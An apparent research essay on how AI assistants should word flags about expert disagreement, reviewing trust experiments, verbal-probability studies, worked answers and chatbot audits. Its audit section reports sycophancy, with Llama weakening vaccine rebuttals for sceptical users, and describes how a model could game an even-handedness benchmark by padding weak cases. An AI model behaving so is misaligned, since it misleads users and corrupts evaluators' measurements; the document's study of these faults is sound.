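Giving a range reduced readers' trust only a little, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it much more. Readers given a vague statement have to guess how large the error might be, and they seem to guess high. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as that estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain than readers who saw the figure alone, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar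 results for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people.

Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because readers don't think through what they mean. In another of the online experiments, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The real fall could have been close to zero, yet they trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range. In a separate test, halving or doubling the width of a range didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. If users treat expert disagreement the same way, they will notice the dispute but not how large it is.

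Some readers react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It also describes focus groups about mammograms in which a graph showing the margin of error confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women were more accepting of it. Developers who tested an assistant's flags only on well-educated users could miss these negative reactions.

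### Why disagreement does more damage

These experiments all concerned error ranges. In their review, Gustafson and Rice linked most of the negative effects to disagreement among experts, and they suggest three reasons for the difference. People seem to dislike conflict more than ambiguity. They also tend to average experts' opinions, so a dissenter pulls the average down. And disagreement is the only form of uncertainty that directly provides evidence against the claim.

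If an expert says that a vaccine is between 50% and 70% effective, 60% is a sensible best guess. If a second expert says it is only 20% effective, a reader who gives both equal weight will guess 40%. An error range mostly changes how confident readers should be, while a dissenting expert also changes what their best guess should be. How far the guess should move depends on how many experts in the field agree with the dissenter.

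Newer work makes the contrast less clear. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles. On average, disagreement made attitudes towards the subject of the message slightly less favourable (by 0.12 standard deviations), and so did error ranges and similar technical limits (by 0.15, based on only three studies). Neither had a significant effect on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly (0.09) and had no significant effect on attitudes. Disagreement did make readers feel considerably more uncertain than technical limits did, which fits Gustafson and Rice's explanation.

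Trust in the source seems to suffer even less. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies that compared communicating uncertainty with not communicating it, in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*. They found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies had null results.

Reactions also depend on what people already believe. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather, with 1,601 people in total. Stating uncertainty lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised it among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted. There was no sign that this pushed the two groups further apart. An assistant that admits the limits of an unwelcome finding may therefore earn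 more trust from the users most inclined to reject that finding, though this doesn't justify inventing limits.

A mistaken flag may also be hard to offset. In three experiments with 6,489 people, *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that readers reacted more strongly to signs that evidence was weak than to signs that it was strong. If the same holds for AI answers, wrongly calling good evidence weak would lower users' confidence more than correctly calling it strong would raise it.

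### Masking disagreement and discouraging dissent

Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty examines a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They weighed the advantages of reaching a consensus against those of accurately reporting how much they disagreed. Members of such a group can "jointly accept" a position, letting it stand as the group's view even if some would have chosen another.

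*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two of the reasons Beatty considers for masking disagreement. One is the paternalistic idea that the public benefits when experts speak with one voice, as children supposedly do when their parents put aside differences over how to raise them. The other is that experts want to protect their status as experts, which open disagreement could weaken.

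Neither reason is a good one for an assistant. Adults asking about their own health or vote aren't in the position of children, and they can find the dispute elsewhere in seconds. An assistant may also hide disagreement by accident if it takes a committee's report as proof that every member agreed. It is safer to attribute the position to the committee and, when the question matters, check whether members have published different views.

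Hiding disagreement and discouraging dissent are both ways to prevent confusion. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that dissent can confuse the public and block sound policy, and that private industries have funded research to create doubt. They still argue that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "both misguided and dangerous". One danger is that people who discourage dissent may misjudge which dissent is worthless. For example, discouraging doubts about the 2000 advice on peanuts to avoid confusing parents would have protected mistaken advice.

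Boaz Miller (2021) replies that some dissent is inappropriate and that policy makers can reliably identify it. He gives three conditions. The first is that the process that produced the dissent is politically illegitimate. The second is that the dissent unjustly distributes "inductive risks", the risks of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. For example, if a manufacturer's scientists persuade a regulator to wait for more proof that a chemical is dangerous, and it is, the people exposed to it suffer most of the harm. The third is that the dissenters use a standard of evidence outside the accepted range, such as demanding near-certainty where their field accepts much less.

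Miller also judges a consensus or a dissent by what best explains it. If scientists agree because they have independently found good evidence, their agreement deserves deference. If a few dissent mainly because a sponsor pays them to, their dissent indicates little about the evidence.

An assistant would struggle to apply these conditions. It often won't know who funded a dissenter, and calling a process illegitimate or a risk unjust is a political judgement that many users would contest. The conditions seem more useful as reasons to examine a dispute closely than as grounds for leaving dissenters out of answers.

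The disagreement between Miller and his opponents matters less for an assistant than for a regulator or a research funder. If an assistant reports that 2% of a panel disagreed and explains why, it does not discourage dissent, and it gives the public the accurate picture of the field that Miller wants to protect. The two sides could still disagree about what to leave out, since no answer can list every dissenter.

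### Which disagreements a user needs

As Dries explained to Undark, O'Neill's idea of "intelligent openness" is that people should be able to understand, use and check information. Because people should be able to use information, a practical test of a disagreement is whether it could change what the user decides.

Suppose a patient is considering a knee operation that takes three months to recover from, and would accept it only if it had at least a 70% chance of helping. If surgeons are evenly divided over whether it works, the patient needs to know, because an assistant that simply recommended the operation could lead to the wrong choice. If 95% of surgeons think it works, the other 5% probably won't change the decision. (The share of experts who accept a claim isn't the probability that it is true, but it is often the best guide a patient has.)

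A small minority view can still matter when the possible harm is serious and easy to avoid. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether a herbal tea is safe, and 10% of specialists suspect that it could harm the baby while the other 90% think it is safe. She would want to know about the concern because she can easily drink something else. The assistant should explain the reason for the concern and give the percentages, so that she doesn't think specialists are evenly split.

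Great uncertainty may also make no difference to a person's decision. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes a drug with between a 10% and a 70% chance of improving someone's chronic pain. A patient could hear this and still be quite certain they want it. The paper also argues that people's dislike of ambiguity is no reason to withhold information, since more may be at stake than short-term unpleasantness. An assistant that hid the range to spare the patient discomfort would be making the choice for the patient.

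Mentioning other disagreements can mislead users without helping them. The economist who dissented on the carbon tax was mostly answering a different question, so a user who only wants to know which policy is cheaper loses little if the assistant leaves out his view. Someone who asks whether humans are warming the climate doesn't need to hear that scientists disagree about how fast it will warm, though a coastal planner does. Dissent from people outside the field usually belongs in an answer only if the user has asked about it or is likely to come across it.

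That last exception matters for well-known claims such as the petition against climate science. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms. These are people's own explanations, so they don't prove that fuller information would have prevented their doubts. But a user who already knows about a dispute will notice if an answer ignores it, and may conclude that the assistant is hiding something.

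The assistant often won't know what the user plans to do with the answer. A student asking about the minimum wage may be writing an essay, and another user may be deciding how to vote. Disclosing uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly on average, so it makes sense for the assistant to mention a real division among experts by default, in a sentence that says what they disagree about and how divided they are. It should leave out minor dissent on a settled question unless the user asks or the stakes make it relevant.

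## How to word a flag

A flag can tell users how divided experts are, and about what, in a sentence or two, but wording it involves several choices. Experiments give firm guidance on only one, whether to use numbers or words. Advice on the rest is mostly inferred from studies of news articles, risk messages and AI answers that expressed the model's own uncertainty.

### What to put first

Opening an answer with the best-supported conclusion is probably better than opening with the fact that people disagree, but no experiment has tested this for controversy flags. The closest evidence is from Koehler, who found that perceived agreement did not detectably differ whether the percentages came before or after the experts' comments.

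The main reason to open with the conclusion is that users can miss it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 American adults short AI answers on factual claims and matters of opinion, and asked which side each answer took. Participants were wrong almost 10% of the time, about as often after confident answers as after hedged ones, so a firmer tone is unlikely to help. Stating the conclusion in the first sentence might help, although the study did not vary where the conclusion appeared.

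When experts are divided, the answer should say so first, because that division is the best-supported conclusion. "Economists are split on this" directly answers a question about the minimum wage. But if an answer about the MMR vaccine opens with "This is a controversial topic", some users will stop reading before they learn that the question has a clear answer.

### Numbers, fractions and phrases

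In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (2015), Myers, Maibach and colleagues compared five ways of describing agreement among climate scientists. They showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advert from a scientific society. Each of the advert's five versions gave a different description of the share of climate scientists who "have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". A control group saw an advert for a mobile phone. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had reached this conclusion and rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

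| Wording | Average estimate | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Phone advert (control) | 63% | 49 |
| "An overwhelming majority" | 62% | 46 |
| "More than 9 out of 10", "97 out of 100" and "97%" | between 62% and 78% | between 46 and 68 |
| "97.5%" | 78% | 68 |

The phrase "an overwhelming majority" raised readers' estimates no more than an advert for a phone did. On average, people who saw one of the four numbers gave estimates about 13 points higher than people who saw the phrase. Memory may explain part of this gap, because readers can repeat a number but have to convert a phrase into one. Even so, the result is a good reason to give a figure whenever a reliable one exists.

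Myers and colleagues found that estimates rose with the precision of the wording, but the more precise wordings also stated larger numbers, and they accept that they cannot separate the two effects. The finding is therefore not a reason to add decimal places. They also grouped "97%" with "97 out of 100" in their analysis, so it does not show whether a percentage or a fraction works better, and writers can choose either.

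In a second experiment with 809 people, half guessed the level of agreement before reading a message. Guessing first raised their later estimates by about 7 points, perhaps because they noticed how far off they had been. An assistant that teaches could easily ask for a guess, but this would irritate most users with a quick question. Neither changing "97%" to "more than 97%" nor adding a paragraph on how news coverage creates false balance made a significant difference.

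Phrases do badly partly because readers disagree about what they mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret words for medical risks. The average reading of "common" was 34% in one study and 71% in another. "Rare" averaged about 10%, at least a hundred times the risk it stands for under European rules for drug labels, which reserve the word for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases. In 10 of the 12 samples that gave a preference, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words, although health professionals often use words because they expect patients to struggle with numbers.

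Each reader tends to interpret a word like "likely" fairly consistently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may always take it to mean at least a 50% chance while another always takes it to mean at least 75%. A user who reads many answers from the same assistant may therefore never discover that the assistant uses the word for a different probability.

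Defining a phrase helps little unless the definition appears next to it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by phrases such as "very unlikely". They measured the overlap between each person's range and the official one. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 32% for the phrase alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the range behind a link or in a pop-up did not help substantially. If an assistant defines "most experts" only on a help page, the definition will probably help very few readers.

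If an answer uses both a number and a word, the number should probably come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". Readers leaned towards extreme outcomes when the word came first, as they did when they saw "unlikely" alone. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one. By analogy, "93% of the panel, so nearly all" may work better than "nearly all (93%)".

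Language models also use these words differently from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people read 115 expressions of uncertainty with how two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, used such expressions. The models often wrote words like "possible" when they were considerably more certain than a person using the word would be. Both models are now old and newer ones may differ, but developers should check before letting a model choose between "probably" and "possibly" in a flag.

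A number can also mislead if the answer doesn't make clear what it counts. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence scores on AI answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of it that was right or that came from the cited source, and several switched between readings. A flag that reads "Confidence: 93%" could be misread in the same ways, so "93% of the economists on the panel agreed" is better because it specifies who was counted and what they did.

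All the studies of verbal probability concern how likely something is, not how many experts believe it. Readers probably vary as much in how they interpret "most economists" as in how they interpret "likely". This is an inference, but Myers and colleagues' result makes it a fairly safe one.

### Who disagrees

A flag should first make clear whether the experts or the assistant is unsure. Experiments have compared ways of expressing the assistant's doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested 404 people on eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and only half were right. For two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge.

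| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' answers that were correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to rely on the system (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Of the two wordings, only the first-person one ("I'm not sure") made users significantly more accurate than no hedge did. But users' accuracy did not differ significantly between that wording and the impersonal one ("It's not clear"), so the experiment doesn't establish that the first-person wording works better.

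It does suggest that users read them differently. Among people who saw the impersonal hedge ("It's not clear"), 51.5% attributed the doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw the first-person one. Only 7.4% attributed it to the system's own limits, compared with 20.7%. Users are therefore more likely to take the impersonal hedge as a sign of a dispute, but about half of those who saw it did not. The obvious remedy, though untested, is to name the people who disagree, because "Economists are divided on this" is hard to confuse with "I don't know how economists divide on this."

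The benefit of a hedge also depends on how often the assistant is right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that the impersonal hedge lowered users' accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 points when it was wrong. An assistant that added this hedge at random would therefore lower users' accuracy overall if it was right more than about 57% of the time (15.2 ÷ 26.9). The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong, so its threshold is about 74%. These figures are rough, but today's assistants are right far more often than that on most factual questions, so they need to reserve hedges for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

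Small changes in wording may greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could easily be chance.

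In a newer study, Wu and colleagues measured how far AI answers moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Neutral answers moved them 15.6 points, emphatic ones 13.2 and hedged ones 10.6. On the factual questions the AI was always right, so hedging there left people further from the truth. Plain statements also moved beliefs more than ones with words like "undoubtedly", so a weight-of-evidence statement needs no emphasis.

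Warren and colleagues came closest to testing a controversy flag. In their experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one AI answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers carried a label, percentage or sentence indicating high or low confidence. One low-confidence sentence, attached to a textbook calculation of acceleration, included the words "there may be disagreement in the math world". The calculation is settled, but the sentence flagged it as possibly disputed without explaining why.

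Across all types of mark, before people learned which answers were correct, they rated answers marked low-confidence slightly less accurate than those marked high-confidence (3.62 against 3.77 on a five-point scale). The gap between wrong and right answers was the same size, so the mark influenced people's ratings about as much as whatever they could detect in the answers themselves. Warren and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the sentence about disagreement.

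After naming the experts, the flag should say whether the dissenters have relevant expertise and whether they have a conflict of interest. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, average trust in a dissenting scientist was 5.52 when the scientist's expertise was relevant to the claim and 3.39 when it wasn't. A conflict of interest lowered trust from 4.95 to 3.96. People who reasoned better about science responded more strongly to both expertise and conflicts of interest. So readers can use this information, at least when they judge the person.

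Readers may still get the wrong idea of the field, since even contrarians without relevant expertise made people think experts agreed less in Imundo and Rapp's experiments. It seems wise to give both the dissenter's field and the share of experts who agree with the dissenter.

### What they disagree about

No experiment has compared flags that name the point in dispute with flags that don't, so the evidence for naming it is indirect. When a flag doesn't name the point, users have to guess why experts disagree, and their guesses differ. According to *Why do scientists disagree?*, an American survey found that more educated people tended to blame the complexity of the subject or experts' biases, while less educated people tended to blame incompetence. In a Finnish study of disputes over food additives, educated people favoured self-interest as the explanation. A flag that says only "experts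 disagree" could therefore lead one user to think the problem is hard and another to think the scientists are corrupt.

An experiment with AI answers gives some reason for care in attaching doubt to the exact claim it concerns. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from AI answers. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some for each step of the reasoning and some for individual words. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking steps made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because the scores already felt like a check. Neither reliably improved accuracy.

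The three displays also looked quite different (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), so the level of detail may not explain the results. And Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of a model's numerical uncertainty, not sentences that explain a disagreement, such as "economists agree about the cost but not about who should pay". Still, designers shouldn't assume that a more finely targeted flag makes users more careful.

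### How much space, and what would settle it

For a settled question, one sentence on the minority view is usually enough, and often none is needed. This is an inference from Koehler's experiments, in which opposing comments lowered perceived agreement even among readers who had the exact figures. Koehler also cites older research in which vivid individual cases influenced people more than statistics did. If that applies here, summarising a dissenter's argument should be safer than quoting it, because a quotation draws attention to an individual dissenter, though Koehler did not compare the two.

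An answer doesn't have to give each side space in proportion to its number of supporters. On the carbon tax, a strict ratio would give the dissenters about one word for every 46 on the other side, which is too few to explain their view. The ratio also ignores how useful an argument is to the user. The minority's worry about the herbal tea would deserve a full explanation. NPR's ethics handbook, which Koehler quotes, gives a simpler rule, that reporters should acknowledge in the story when the evidence "weighs heavily on one side".

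The case for describing what evidence would settle a dispute also rests on inference. For an open factual question, this description tells users what to look for in later news and shows that the disagreement isn't just a clash of opinions. It also helps whoever writes the flag, because if no finding could settle the dispute, it is probably about values and the flag should present it that way. On a settled question, the answer should describe the evidence that settled it. Adding "more research is needed", which is nearly always true, would make the vaccine question sound open.

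### Three worked answers

Suppose a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare flag | The link between the MMR vaccine and autism is controversial, so you should talk to your doctor. |
| Falsely balanced | Many scientists say that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Others point to children who developed symptoms soon after vaccination and say that more research is needed. |
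| Weighted | No. Large studies have found that autism is no more common in children who had the MMR vaccine than in children who didn't. One of them followed more than 650,000 children in Denmark. The claim spread after a small 1998 study that later proved fraudulent. Parents sometimes notice the first signs of autism soon after the vaccination because both tend to come at around the same age. |

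The weighted answer opens with "No" because the question has an answer. It drops "controversial", which describes the public argument, not the science. It replaces "many scientists" with a description of the studies, because "many" leaves room for a large opposing camp and the parent may reasonably want to know why scientists are confident. It keeps the parents' observation, because someone who asks this question has probably heard it, but explains it instead of presenting it as evidence for the other side.

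The answer gives no percentage of scientists because the most obvious figure is about vaccine safety in general. That figure, from van der Linden and colleagues' messages, is that 90% of medical scientists consider vaccines safe. Using it here would suggest that one scientist in ten believes in the link with autism.

American users may also have seen that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website in November 2025 to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. If a user raises this, the assistant should acknowledge it and explain that the change was not based on new studies showing that MMR causes autism. Saying only that "health authorities disagree" would be true, but it would give the parent no way to judge the disagreement.

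The second user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare flag | Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. |
| Falsely balanced | Some economists say that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Others say that employers can absorb any increase without cutting staff. |
| Weighted | Economists are divided, and the effect probably depends on the size of the increase. In a poll of economists at leading US universities more than ten years ago, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. Much of the dispute is about whether employers respond by hiring fewer people or by raising prices and accepting lower profits. Studies of large increases in low-wage areas would help most, because small increases affect few workers.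 |

Here the bare flag does little harm, since economists are divided. But a bare flag on the carbon tax would read almost the same, so a user who saw both couldn't tell an even split from a 93-to-2 one.

Presenting two sides is also reasonable on this question, but the second answer is falsely balanced because it pairs a common view with an extreme one. Hardly any economist thinks that employers could absorb *any* increase, however large. The weighted version describes economists' actual disagreement. It also includes the 27% who were uncertain, whom a two-sided format leaves out, and gives the age of the poll, because opinion may have changed since.

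The last question is whether the user's country should adopt a carbon tax.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare flag | Carbon taxes are controversial, and experts disagree about them. |
| Falsely balanced | Supporters say that a carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions. Critics say that fuel-economy rules do the same job for less. Both sides make strong arguments. |
| Weighted | A carbon tax would probably cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. In a poll of economists at leading US universities more than ten years ago, 93% thought so and 2% disagreed. Whether your country should adopt one also depends on what you value. A carbon tax raises fuel prices, which can hit poorer households hardest unless the government returns the money to them. If you care more about using less oil than about the cost of cutting carbon, fuel-economy rules may suit you better. |

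The falsely balanced answer presents a disagreement about aims as one about costs, on which economists largely agree. The weighted answer separates the two and is firm only about the cost. Its poll figure comes directly after the claim the economists voted on, so that readers don't mistake it for support for the tax itself. The last two sentences replace "experts disagree" with the considerations that lead informed people to different conclusions, and let the user choose between them.

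The answer leaves out the dissenting economist, whose doubts about a worldwide tax would matter only to a user who asked whether one country's tax would do much about climate change.

### Common faults

The easiest fault to find is probably the stock caveat that an assistant puts at the end of answer after answer, such as "opinions on this topic vary, so consider multiple perspectives". An editor can test such a sentence by moving it to a different answer. If it fits an answer about vaccines as well as one about the minimum wage, users learn nothing about either topic from it, and the assistant should delete it or replace it with something specific.

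"Some say", "critics argue" and "it has been suggested" all leave out who holds the view and how many people do. The test is whether the assistant can replace "some" with a group and a share, such as "2% of the economists polled". If it can't, either it hasn't found out who disagrees or the view has no supporters worth reporting.

A consensus figure borrowed from a related claim is harder to spot because the number itself is correct. For example, an answer might cite the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the climate to support a particular forecast for 2100, or the 93% figure on the carbon tax to support adopting one. Editors can catch this by comparing the original survey question with the sentence in the answer. If the two differ in meaning, the figure doesn't belong there. Models may be prone to this error because well-known figures appear near many related claims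 in their training data, but that is a guess.

An answer that presents a value dispute as a factual one often says "the evidence is mixed" on whether a government *should* do something. The writer can check for this by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted all the relevant facts. Many people would still disagree about the carbon tax. The reverse mistake is to call a factual question about vaccines "a matter of personal belief", which makes the evidence sound like a question of taste.

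The last fault is to report a dissenting view without the context needed to judge it. "However, one scientist disputes this" leaves out the scientist's field, how many colleagues agree, any financial interest and how much of the main claim the scientist accepts. For instance, an answer that called the economist who dissented on surge pricing an opponent of the policy would misrepresent both him and his profession. If the assistant can't find this context, it should say so, or leave the dissent out if the question is settled and the user hasn't asked about it.

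## How AI assistants flag controversy now and how users respond

Developers need to know how often an assistant's answers have these faults and how users react. Researchers have audited chatbots' answers on health and science, and AI companies test their models for political bias, but neither kind of test measures false balance very well. Experiments have tested how users respond to a balanced chatbot, a disclaimer and a warning of political bias, which are similar to controversy flags but not the same.

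### Audits of what chatbots write

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated the 250 answers and found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% altogether. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

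The raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but they also scored accuracy and completeness. An answer could have failed for leaving out an important risk, for example. BMJ Group gives no separate figure for false balance, so the 49.6% doesn't show how common it was.

Tiller and colleagues also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, which they accept may have overstated how common problematic answers are. CIDRAP's headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, leaves this out, so a reader could easily think it describes ordinary medical questions.

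In the audit, open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other 9, along with 75 of the 126 answers that had no serious problem. Lists may be especially prone to false balance because they can put a proven treatment next to a useless one without distinguishing between them. The audit did not test this explanation, but a developer could by comparing answers to "Does this treatment work?" and "What treatments are there?"

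The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Perhaps models learn the rebuttals of vaccine myths well because doctors and journalists have published so many, while much of the text about supplements comes from people who sell them. An audit that covered only famous controversies would probably overestimate how well a chatbot performs.

Nearly all the answers were confident, with few caveats, and the chatbots refused only two questions. This suggests that they rarely just called a topic controversial and left it there, although a confident answer can still present two sides as equal. The companies have since replaced these models, so the audit is better evidence of which questions cause trouble than of how often current assistants fail.

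Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for false balance more directly. Cheon's concern was that a sycophantic model, one that shades its answers towards what the user seems to want, might present settled science to a doubtful user as one view among several. The study collected 135,000 answers from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others stated a myth as the user's own view. Each came in versions that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

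The models' answers showed almost no false balance, however sceptical the user was. An automated judge scored them near zero on a scale from 0 to 3. Cheon also counted phrases that assert a consensus, hedge or set up two sides. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones, while its rates of hedges and two-sided phrases barely changed. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose by about half as much, and Mistral's stayed almost the same.

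More consensus phrases don't necessarily make an answer firmer, so Cheon had another judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. The judge picked the answer written for the sceptic as firmer in 63.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The change therefore went beyond style, though it was far from universal.

This is reassuring about sycophancy, but it also means neutral users saw only about a third as much consensus language as strong sceptics did on the same questions. Neutral users need that information too, since people in Cook and colleagues' experiment underestimated the climate consensus even without reading anything misleading. The user's tone affected how clearly Llama stated the weight of evidence, which should depend on the evidence itself.

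Llama's behaviour also changed with the topic. The table shows how much more or less often it used consensus phrases when the user was strongly sceptical instead of neutral.

| Type of prompt | Climate change | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an established fact | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Myth stated as the user's view | +0.133 | −0.050 |

When a sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama's rebuttal became weaker, though on climate change it had become stronger. Vaccines are also the topic on which a weak answer could do the most harm. A rebuttal can use fewer consensus phrases and still be clearly one-sided, so a fall in those phrases isn't the same as false balance. The problem may also be specific to Llama, since Qwen's statements of vaccine facts became firmer by about as much as its statements about climate.

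Cheon then ran five-turn conversations about climate change in which the user grew steadily more sceptical and ended with a conspiracy theory. Llama's average firmness score hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score fell by 0.38 for statements of fact and rose by 0.50 for rebuttals of myths. These figures are rough because they come from few questions. If the pattern is real, a user could end such a conversation knowing that a particular myth is wrong but with a vaguer idea of what scientists have established.

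A test that asks one question at a time would miss this, and it could also mistake a model that doesn't register the user's scepticism for one that registers it but doesn't change its answers. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was always right for Llama and Qwen, but right at most 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked steady only because it did not represent the user's scepticism. That is a little too strong, because 72% is better than chance. Mistral's answers did become more assertive over five turns.

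Cheon leaves open whether large commercial models behave the same way. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested six models, including the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of their 160 prompts stated the user's belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged that belief. Adas and colleagues conclude that models adapt their answers to the prompt even on factual questions, and can reinforce a user's bias.

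This seems to conflict with Cheon's result. The results may differ partly because a model told to find support for the user's view is following an instruction, while Cheon's users only expressed doubt. Adas and colleagues also pushed the models to answer yes or no, which left little room to flag controversy.

They did record answers that took neither side, including refusals and hedges, and called them "balanced reasoning". That label suits a question such as whether abortion is justified. But they also classed the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change as "opinion-based", and taking neither side on that claim is false balance. Anyone who averaged the results across the "opinion-based" topics would treat neutrality as good in both cases. The audit's questions would need to be sorted by how settled the evidence is before its figures could show whether a model flags the right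 ones.

None of these audits covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer at the end of 2026. The audits give some reason to think outright false balance is uncommon on the best-known settled questions, but less reason to think so for obscure health topics, long conversations or requests for lists.

### What tests of even-handedness reward

AI companies also test whether their models treat the two sides of politics alike. Equal treatment is different from flagging controversy correctly, and the two can conflict on factual questions.

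Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in US politics and nine kinds of task. Both prompts in a pair make the same sort of request from opposite sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican health policies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. The main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which the two answers are rated similarly helpful. A second score measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, and a third measures how often the tested model refuses.

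| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The even-handedness score compares the two answers with each other, not with the evidence. Suppose one prompt asks for research showing that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and the other asks for research showing the opposite. An honest assistant would find much more evidence for the first claim. Since the grader checks for similar depth and strength of evidence, it might rate that answer higher and fail the pair. A model could pass by adding filler to the weak case or leaving evidence out of the strong one. If 15 of the 150 topics were this lopsided and the grader failed every pair on them, an honest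 model could score no more than 90%, while a model that made every pair look balanced could score 100%.

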